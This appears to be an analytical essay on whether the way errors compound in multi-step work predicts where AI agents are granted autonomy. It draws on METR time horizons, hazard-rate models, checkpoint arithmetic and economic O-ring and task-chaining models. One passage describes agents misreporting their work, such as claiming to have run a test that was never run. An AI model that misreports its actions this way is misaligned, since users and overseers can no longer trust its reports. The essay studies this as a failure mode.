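# Error compounding as a predictor of where AI autonomy spreads

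## Local and cascading errors, and the prediction drawn from them

If an AI system captions 100 unrelated pictures and gets the 40th wrong, the other 99 captions are still good. A mistake can do more damage when the system moves a company's customer records to a new database in 100 steps, each of which works on the output of the step before. If it swaps day and month in every date at the 40th step, the remaining 60 steps build on wrong dates, and the finished database may be useless even though the system made no other mistake. Error compounding is the usual name for this effect, in which one mistake spoils the work that depends on it.

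The prediction drawn from this contrast is that people will let AI systems work on their own first in jobs like the captioning, and only later in jobs like the migration. A system that gets 99 steps in 100 right will produce about 99 good captions in every 100, but it will complete the whole migration without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. The prediction is harder to test, because jobs differ in many other ways, and several of those differences would produce much the same pattern.

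### Agents, autonomy and delegation

These systems are mostly agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to take a sequence of actions towards a goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The central component is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it. Each action starts from what earlier actions left behind, so a small mistake early in a run can cascade into high-impact actions, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. The loop also gives the agent a chance to notice and repair mistakes, so dependence between steps does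 not by itself make a run fail.

Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. It depends partly on settings. The software around the model can stop and wait for approval, as Reid and colleagues note, so the same model may have a great deal of autonomy in one product and very little in another. Delegation is handing a task to an AI system, with or without a later check. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a narrower definition that also requires assigning authority and responsibility for the outcome. If a company has an agent do the migration while an engineer approves all 100 steps, it has delegated the work but granted almost no autonomy. The prediction is about autonomy, so figures on how many people use AI for a job do not settle whether it is correct.

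A local error damages only the step or item in which the system made it. A cascading error makes later steps, or other systems, go wrong.

### Four properties of a mistake

The prediction concerns only dependence between steps, the degree to which a step's success relies on earlier steps having been right. Dependence is close to zero in the captioning and close to total in the migration. Most work lies somewhere between, like a report whose chapters share one table of figures. Calling a mistake "cascading" also tends to suggest that nobody noticed it in time, that nobody can undo it, and that it did great harm, but each of these can be true or false separately.

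Whether an error spreads does not determine whether it can be undone or how much harm it does. An agent that emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer has made a local error, because no later step fails as a result, but it cannot take the message back. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues group sending an external email with executing a trade or deleting a database, as actions that call for stricter safeguards than drafting an email. A wrong line of code may break forty programs that rely on it, yet a programmer who finds it can restore the earlier version in a minute. However, restoring the code does not undo what the programs did in the meantime, such as sending out wrong bills. A wrong drug dose may kill one patient and spread no further, while a wrong colour in a slide template spreads to every slide and hurts nobody.

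How soon somebody notices a mistake depends on the work and on what the agent reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, has a category for "execution misrepresentation", in which an agent's account of what it did differs from what it did, including whether it acted at all. An agent that reports a test it never ran gives its user a reason not to look for mistakes. The delay before someone notices also matters for dependence, because a cascade continues until someone stops it. If an alarm goes off at step 41 of the migration, the company repeats one or two steps, but if the first sign of trouble is a customer's complaint a month later, it may have to redo sixty steps and a month of business.

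Published schemes often blur these distinctions. The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) sorts agents' errors into three tiers. The lower two measure spread, with the lowest covering errors that have limited effect beyond a single agent and the middle one covering errors that reach several agents or components. The top tier measures harm, covering "critical" failures such as safety violations and security breaches. A security breach that stays inside one agent therefore fits both the lowest tier and the top one. Tomašev and colleagues are more careful, and list criticality, verifiability and reversibility separately among eleven characteristics of a task. Their list omits dependence between steps. The closest characteristic is complexity, which they link to the number of sub-steps, but a task can have many steps that don't depend on each other, as the 100 captions show.

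### Simon's watchmakers

The idea that the structure of a job limits the damage from a mishap is much older than AI agents. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch where Tempus has one, but when the phone rings he loses only his work on the current assembly.

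Simon supposed a 1 in 100 chance of interruption each time a part is added. Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 attempts out of a million, and loses on average 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora completes nine units out of ten on the first try, and loses about five parts' worth when he fails. From these figures, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. The estimate is rough because it counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and use all ten. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives a factor of about 2,000, which doesn't change the argument.

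The interruption rate matters far more. At 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, Tempus needs only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Stable units save much more time for a worker who is often interrupted than for one who seldom is. For AI, this suggests that the gap between local and cascading work should be widest while agents make many mistakes and narrow as they improve, unless people respond by giving them longer jobs.

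The parable fits AI work imperfectly because an interruption is not quite a mistake. When Tempus is interrupted, his watch falls apart and he knows it at once. But a unit with the wrong gear is as stable as a good one, so Hora would build it into the watch without noticing. Stable units keep mistakes from spreading only if somebody tests each unit before going on.

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective, so that each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 trials. All the gain comes from learning immediately that one part is right. Simon thought the watchmaker example understated how much such structure saves and the safe example possibly overstated it.

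He also explained why an effect that is local at first may not stay local. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, the parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. He gave the example of a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is almost even throughout the building. Similarly, a mistake in one department's records can be harmless to everyone else this week but spread to the whole company's accounts by the end of the quarter.

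### Perrow's complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through disasters, above all the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, he placed technological systems on two scales. Interactive complexity is the extent to which separate failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot at first understand. Tight coupling is the extent to which trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. According to the book's 1999 edition, processes in a tightly coupled system cannot wait, their order is fixed, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack, so buffers must be designed in from the start. Perrow insisted that both qualities are matters of degree.

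He argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are high on both scales, and in that sense "normal". Three Mile Island had four failures within thirteen seconds, including a relief valve that stuck open and the indicator for that valve. *Book Review*, a set of university course notes on Perrow's book, explains that the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the coolant. An agent's report that a step is complete can similarly mislead its user.

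Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, gives an example for each combination of complexity and coupling. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled; a post office is neither. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or put off a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so everyone understands what has failed, but the failure still brings down other parts. The dam is the useful case here because it shows that errors can cascade even when people understand how.

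Tight coupling differs from dependence between steps, so two jobs with equally dependent steps may leave very different amounts of room for repair. The migration's steps depend on each other as much as a job's steps can, but an engineer can halt it overnight, inspect the half-built database and go back to a saved copy. This counts as slack by Perrow's criteria, and a chemical reaction has none.

The main objection to Perrow is that he treated coupling as too fixed. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his two scales but reject his pessimism, because designers can often loosen a system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Perrow later conceded in *Accidents,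 Normal* that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, since the many computer failures caused by the change to the year 2000 stayed isolated. In the same article, he distinguishes how far a failure spreads from how much harm it does. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other necessary conditions, such as a large population nearby, were missing.

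The objection complicates the prediction about AI, because a company that badly wants to use agents can split the work into pieces, save copies and add tests until mistakes stay local. Someone who looked only afterwards would find autonomy and local errors together, and might conclude that the errors were local before the company used agents.

### The prediction, and what would refute it

The falsifiable prediction is that if AI systems do two kinds of work equally well, and both are equally valuable to automate, the one in which more of the mistakes stay local will reach a given level of autonomy earlier.

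"Equally well" can mean two things. If it means the same error rate per step, the prediction follows partly from arithmetic, since dependent steps make the whole job fail more often and give people an obvious reason to grant agents less autonomy. If it means the same success rate for the whole job, the prediction is stronger, implying that people are warier of cascading work even when agents finish it just as reliably, perhaps because a failure there is harder to trace and repair. Evidence for the weaker reading doesn't establish the stronger one. On either reading, a fair comparison would also match the two kinds of work on reversibility and harm, and would judge how far errors spread in the work as it was done before anyone rebuilt it for agents.

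The clearest evidence against the prediction would be matched pairs in which the cascading work repeatedly got autonomy first. The prediction would also fail if dependence correlated with late autonomy in the raw data but explained nothing once researchers controlled for other differences between jobs, and this may be the more likely refutation. A single exception would prove little, since a company may accept large risks for a large enough reward. Early autonomy in captioning is also weak evidence for the prediction, because every rival explanation predicts it too.

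There are four main rivals:

- Verification cost: AI gets autonomy first where people or machines can cheaply tell whether its output is right.
- Capability and training data: AI gets autonomy first where it is simply best at the work, often because developers had plenty of examples or automatic feedback to train it on.
- Liability and regulation: autonomy comes late where the law or the threat of a lawsuit demands a responsible human, which would by itself explain a slow spread in safety-critical work.
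- Economic value: companies grant autonomy first where it saves or earns them the most.

Software shows how hard it is to separate the effect of compounding errors from those of verification cost and capability. The parts of a program depend heavily on one another, so the prediction alone implies that autonomy would reach software late. But Reid and colleagues treat software engineering as the exceptional field in which agents work well, because programs can check the output, errors surface quickly, and the resulting feedback is good for training models. The first two reasons concern verification cost, and the third concerns capability. They list law and long-range planning among the fields where agents struggle most. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, while in long-range planning nobody can say what the best plan was, and early errors compound over every later step. The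 prediction and the verification account explain the difficulty with planning equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The two accounts can be tested on jobs where their predictions differ. If an agent translates a thousand separate product labels into a language that nobody at the company reads, its errors are local but hard to check for. Errors can cascade when an agent changes a large program, but a thorough set of automatic tests makes them easy to catch. If companies let agents work unsupervised on the program well before they allow it for the labels, and the two jobs are otherwise comparable, then the difficulty of checking is a better predictor of autonomy than whether errors cascade.

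## Probability models of error over many steps

The 37 percent chance of a flawless migration comes from the simplest model of compounding errors. It assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that nobody repairs mistakes. The agent then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all n steps right with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the result is 0.366.

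The same formula gives the same 37 percent chance that all 100 captions are right, but the customer can still use the 99 or so good ones. So the p^n rule matters for any job that is worthless unless every part is right, even if the parts are unrelated. A publisher who would have to pulp a printed catalogue over one wrong caption faces the same odds as the company with the database.

Success over a long chain is very sensitive to p. At 99 percent per step, an agent's chance of finishing without a mistake drops to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, that takes 693 steps, and the agent completes the 100-step migration 90 percent of the time. To complete it 99 percent of the time, the agent could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the migration feasible but adds less than one good caption per hundred, which users of the captioning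 system would hardly notice. If people grant autonomy once a job mostly succeeds, they should grant it first for local work and then, after a small improvement in p, rather suddenly for cascading work.

### METR's time horizons

The p^n model is hard to apply to real work because nobody can say how many steps a job has. "Write the import script" might be one step or fifty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success.

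METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The set it used until the spring of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To get the human times, METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. There are typically about four attempts per task, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report, but for 29 percent of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve to the agent's results:

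success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the formula gives one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and if β is 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also leaves out jobs that split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, since many people could share them out. By that rule, captioning pictures is a task of about a minute however many pictures there are, while the migration counts at its full length. An agent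 with a horizon of only a few minutes may therefore be able to do local work, and longer horizons matter mainly for work whose steps depend on each other.

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

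METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The new results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse at work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

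The trend in time horizons deserves more trust than any single horizon estimate. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only its unpublished tasks, which lowered the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks changed doubling times by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

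### Ord's half-life

METR's curve shows how success rates fall as tasks get longer but does not explain why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed an explanation very close to p^n. In its model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, however much of the task it has already completed. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given success so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay, so every agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon.

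An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate because the agent has to get through both halves. In the same way, an agent that can manage one day's work but not two might have a 50 percent chance of getting through one day's work and only a 25 percent chance of getting through two.

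Under this model, the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success at any given task length about four years after they reached 50%. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives about 22 months.

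The evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive at best. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, whereas a constant hazard would make it a third, but Ord put the difference within the noise. He found that his curve fitted the results about as well overall as METR's, with one parameter instead of two, though he did not compare them formally. He also read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task. If he is right, METR's data would directly support the idea that compounding is what limits agents on long tasks.

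### The Weibull correction

The constant rate lasted less than a year. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive, and the following month Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction. The Weibull curve has an extra number, k, that lets the hazard change along the way. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

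S(t) = 0.5^(t^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1 it rises, as with a machine that wears out. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and his estimate for the people who attempted METR's tasks is about 0.37. The table compares these curves and METR's own curve, with β set to 1, for a worker with a one-hour horizon.

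| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 (agents) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |

If an agent's hazard rate (its chance of failing at each moment, given that it hasn't failed yet) falls as a task goes on, agents succeed more often on tasks longer than their time horizon than Ord first thought, and less often on shorter ones. For four-hour tasks, the two predicted success rates differ by a factor of three.

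A curve with two adjustable parameters always fits at least as well as its one-parameter special case, so the better fit alone is weak evidence. Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model in the data. The Weibull curve has no extra parameter over METR's curve, which fitted slightly better in Hamilton's analysis. The two did similarly well when METR tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting. METR's curve also has a falling hazard when β is 1 or less, so the conclusion that the hazard falls doesn't depend on preferring the Weibull.

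The choice of probability model matters a great deal at high reliability, where there is least data. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what the newest AI models have, would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes with a constant hazard, 24 minutes on METR's curve with β = 1, and two minutes on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord calls these 99% horizons deeply uncertain, and in a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length to measure them. A job in which one mistake ruins everything needs success rates of about 99%, so the prediction about cascading work depends most on the probability models at the success rates where they are weakest.

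### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a falling hazard

METR records only whether a run succeeded in the end, so the hazard at the third hour comes from comparing three-hour tasks with shorter ones. A falling hazard in these data therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, as they might if most failures came from misreading the instructions early.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord had already pointed out in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. Both hazards are constant. The agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 81 percent of the easy ones and 1 percent of the hard ones, an average of 41 percent, compared with 25 percent under a single constant hazard.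 Half the runs fail in the first hour, but only 18 percent of the survivors fail in the second, because nine in ten of them are on easy tasks. On 15-minute tasks, the mixture gives a success rate of 77 percent, compared with 84 percent under the single constant hazard. The mixture therefore differs from a constant hazard in the same direction as the Weibull on both shorter and longer tasks.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64 and all fail on one in 64. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found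 that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range.

Variation in task difficulty weakens the case that compounding errors are the main obstacle. When an agent fails a task six times out of six, the cause is probably something it cannot do rather than an accumulation of slips. This variation also means that a company may be able to grant autonomy on long tasks sooner than the averages suggest, if it can tell in advance which ones are easy. In the example, the agent completes 66 percent of easy four-hour tasks, twice its average of 33 percent for tasks of that length.

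### Recovery

All the formulas so far treat a mistake as final, but an agent that sees an error message can often try again. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability q at each step and repairs a share r of its mistakes before later steps build on them. The chance that a step causes a lasting failure falls from q to q(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps becomes (1 − q(1 − r))^n.

With q at 1 percent, an agent that repairs half its mistakes completes the 100-step migration 61 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without repairs. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. Going from 80 to 90 percent repaired doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at any given success rate. Since r can vary from job to job, two jobs with the same number of dependent steps can have very different success rates.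 A job where mistakes show up quickly and clearly may be safe to hand over even though its errors could cascade.

If an agent always repairs the same share r of its mistakes, its hazard is q(1 − r) at every step, which is lower than q but still constant. This also undermines Ord's early suggestion that a constant hazard would mean agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The shape of the curve cannot distinguish an agent that rarely errs from one that errs often but recovers well. Telling them apart requires experiments that follow individual mistakes through a run.

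The formula leaves out the work a repair takes and the chance that the repair makes things worse. It also assumes that the agent notices the mistake at once. Many failures leave no sign in the final state that anything went wrong, so someone has to look for them.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point at which someone checks the work, or saves a copy to restore, before building on it. Suppose the migration has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and mistakes are found only when someone checks. If the only check comes at the end, the job passes 37 percent of the time and otherwise has to start again. Finishing takes 1/0.366 = 2.73 attempts on average, or about 273 steps.

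Now suppose the company checks the work every ten steps and saves a copy whenever it passes. A block of ten steps is right 90.4 percent of the time, so it needs 1.106 attempts on average. Ten blocks take about 111 steps and 11 checks, which is eight more checks and 163 fewer steps than if the company checked only at the end.

| Steps between checks | Average steps in total | Average number of checks |
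|---|---|---|
| 100 | 273 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 165 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 111 | 11 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few checkpoints. Moving from a check every ten steps to a check at every step saves only ten more steps and requires 90 more checks. The best spacing therefore depends on how much work a check takes compared with a step.

The same arithmetic applies to Simon's watchmakers, except that they notice every loss immediately. If every mistake in the migration caused a visible failure and forced a restart, the migration would take about 173 steps on average instead of 273. The extra 100 steps are work the agent does after a mistake but before anyone notices it.

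Imperfect checks affect the outcome more than they affect the amount of work. If each check catches only nine bad blocks in ten, a company that checks every ten steps will finish with a sound database about 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a company that runs a single final check of the same quality. Both figures assume that the checker is no more likely to miss the mistakes the agent missed, which is doubtful if the checker is another copy of the same AI model.

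The calculation of 111 steps also assumes that mistakes are random, so an agent that fails a block may succeed when it tries again. If a block contains something the agent always gets wrong, as with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 never completed, it will fail every time. The checkpoint then only shows where the agent is stuck, which is still useful because a person can take over that block and hand the rest back to the agent.

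### Independence, and the step from success to adoption

The p^n rule assumes that mistakes are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, but real mistakes often come in groups. An agent might misread its instructions in one run out of ten and get a tenth of the steps wrong in those runs, while making no mistakes in the rest. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent per step, but it would complete the 100-step job 90 percent of the time, not the 37 percent that p^n predicts. The standard way of fitting METR's curve also treats all runs as independent given the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", though they add that the fitted curves may still be sound.

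Even a perfect model of success rates would support only the weaker version of the prediction about autonomy, which compares jobs with the same error rate per step. These formulas don't distinguish between two jobs with the same success rate, even if failures in one are more serious or harder to find.

The amount of autonomy that a given success rate allows depends on the task. METR points out that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work that is critical and hard to check is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A programmer with good automated tests, however, might be willing to use an agent that fails half the time. METR also cautions in the same note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will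 take a person longer.

Success rates on test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the method, since Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate the METR horizons. But even if those horizons were only a few times too long, agents would be much less reliable on companies' own work than the horizons suggest.

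## Economic models of which steps are handed to AI

How a company will use an agent depends on the agent's success rate, but also on the cost of a mistake, the cost of a person's time, and how long it takes to check the agent's work. Several economic models include these factors, and some contradict the prediction. Dependence between steps makes mistakes more expensive, but it can also make checking quicker, because checking the finished product once may show whether all the earlier steps were right.

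### The O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake at any of n tasks can ruin the product. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

Here B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty or one who lowers every product's value by 5 percent. The p^n rule is the special case in which every mistake ruins the product and all workers are equally reliable.

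Because the qualities multiply, the damage a careless worker does depends on how reliable the other workers are. Suppose that, at one task out of ten, a company replaces a person who is 99 percent reliable with an AI system that is 95 percent reliable. If the other nine workers are also 99 percent reliable, the company loses 3.7 percent of the whole product's value. If they are only 90 percent reliable, it loses 1.5 percent, since many of the products would have failed anyway. In captioning, the same replacement reduces only the value of the captions, by 4 percent. So far the model supports the prediction, since an AI system that is less reliable than people does the most damage where many careful people depend on one another.

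Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers spot a ruined item and stop working on it. The most reliable workers then end up in the last stages, because an item has more work in it by that point. His example is Rembrandt, who had assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure before he did the face and hands. If AI is the less reliable worker, it should get the early steps. Although the most steps depend on early work, an early mistake wastes very little because Kremer's workers notice it immediately. If nobody noticed until the end, a mistake would waste the whole product whichever stage it came from.

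Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extended Kremer's model by giving each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and so can take greater care over strategy.

This effect can be large. Suppose the lawyer divides the day equally among four essential tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If software takes over one task, each of the others gets a third more time, and the product of their three qualities rises by a factor of 2.37. The overall result would then be no worse even if the software did its task only 42 percent as well as the lawyer did. Extra time usually improves quality less than this, so a realistic threshold would be higher, but it could still be below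 the lawyer's own standard. Dependence between tasks can therefore be a reason to automate a task as well as a reason not to. It also makes the gain from automating one task depend on which others the company has automated, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that companies may adopt AI for several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly.

### Chains of AI steps with a single check

The O-ring models concern who performs each task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also ask where a person should check AI's work. In their model, a company must complete a fixed sequence of steps, each of which can be manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI passes its output unchecked to the next AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps in which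 a person checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might ask an AI system to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report.

Only automated steps give AI autonomy in the sense used here, and in this model they exist only inside chains, because someone has to check any AI step that stands alone. The company checks only the last output because it is trying to save human time, and the model treats the AI's own work as free. If the output is wrong, the person asks the AI to do the whole chain again. The expected human time for a chain is

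t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last output once, and each q is the chance that the AI gets that step right. The time t stays the same however long the chain is, so adding a step costs only a lower chance of passing the check.

Suppose each attempt at a step takes four minutes of prompting and checking, and the AI gets the step right 95 percent of the time. On average, the step takes 4/0.95 = 4.21 minutes of human time. The step before it would take a person three minutes, or 4.21 minutes if the AI did it and someone checked it separately, so on its own it should stay with the person. But if the AI does both steps and the person checks only the second output, the pair takes 4/(0.95 × 0.95) = 4.43 minutes. Giving the earlier step to the AI adds 0.22 minutes, compared with three minutes if a person does it, so the AI should do both steps.

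Compounding still limits which steps are handed to the AI. If the AI succeeds at the earlier step with probability r, the pair takes 4.21/r minutes. When r is below about 58 percent, this exceeds the 7.21 minutes of the mixed arrangement, so the person keeps the earlier step.

An example from Demirer and colleagues shows that handing AI a step it usually fails can save time. The AI succeeds 95 percent of the time at the first of three steps, 30 percent at the second and 90 percent at the third. A person would need 25 minutes for the first step, six for the second and eight for the third. Prompting the AI and checking its output once would take 25 minutes at the first step, three and a half at the second and four at the third. The fastest arrangement is to let the AI attempt all three steps and check only the last output. This takes 15.6 minutes on average, including retries, even though the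 chain fails about three times in four. Assigning each step to whoever does it faster in isolation takes 35.4 minutes. If a person did the middle step, someone would also have to spend at least 25 minutes on the first, either doing it or prompting the AI and checking its output.

### How dependence can attract AI

Under the formula, a single check at the end is best for the 100-step migration because it requires the fewest checks on average. More frequent checkpoints would save much of the AI's work, but a company that pays nothing for that work has no reason to add them.

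The captions would need far more checking than the migration. An error in the 40th caption doesn't show up in the 100th, so being sure of all 100 would mean checking every one. In the migration, later steps depend on earlier ones, so a mistake anywhere shows up at the end and a single check can cover many steps. A company that insists on everything being right would therefore give AI more autonomy in the migration than in the captioning, which is the reverse of the prediction. The predicted order returns if the company accepts 99 good captions out of 100 and doesn't check any of them. The model leaves out that option because it requires every step to succeed.

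This result depends on the model's assumptions that the final check always catches a mistake, that a longer chain takes no longer to check, and that a failed attempt adds only the time to check another one. Demirer and colleagues discuss the second assumption and argue that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would have taken by itself. In the two-step example, the AI keeps both steps as long as the check, originally four minutes, takes less than about 6.5 minutes. For a finished database of customer records, the increase in checking time could be much larger.

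The assumption that every mistake is noticed matters more. In a silent failure, the final state shows no sign that anything went wrong. Suppose the person in the example misses one wrong output in ten, and never makes a mistake when doing the earlier step by hand. Giving that step to the AI saves 2.8 minutes each time, but raises the share of wrong results that get through from about 0.5 to 1.1 percent. This is worthwhile unless a wrong result does harm equivalent to more than about eight and a half hours of work. A badly formatted report does less harm than that, but swapped dates in a customer database could easily do more. The error-structure prediction therefore applies again when mistakes escape the check and do serious harm afterwards.

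The order of steps also affects whether a company uses AI. Suppose AI succeeds 70 percent of the time on two steps and 30 percent of the time on two others. If the good and bad steps alternate, then with the human times Demirer and colleagues chose, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are adjacent, the company chains them and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Improvements in AI can also leave the best arrangement unchanged for a long time and then suddenly make a longer chain worthwhile. The p^n rule also implied that autonomy would arrive abruptly in cascading work, but because of a jump in the chance of success rather than because the company rearranges the work to avoid a check.

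### Three tests of the chaining model

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on data about where people already use AI. They took their tasks from O*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had judged each task's exposure to AI, defined as whether access to a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. Data on actual use came from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks.

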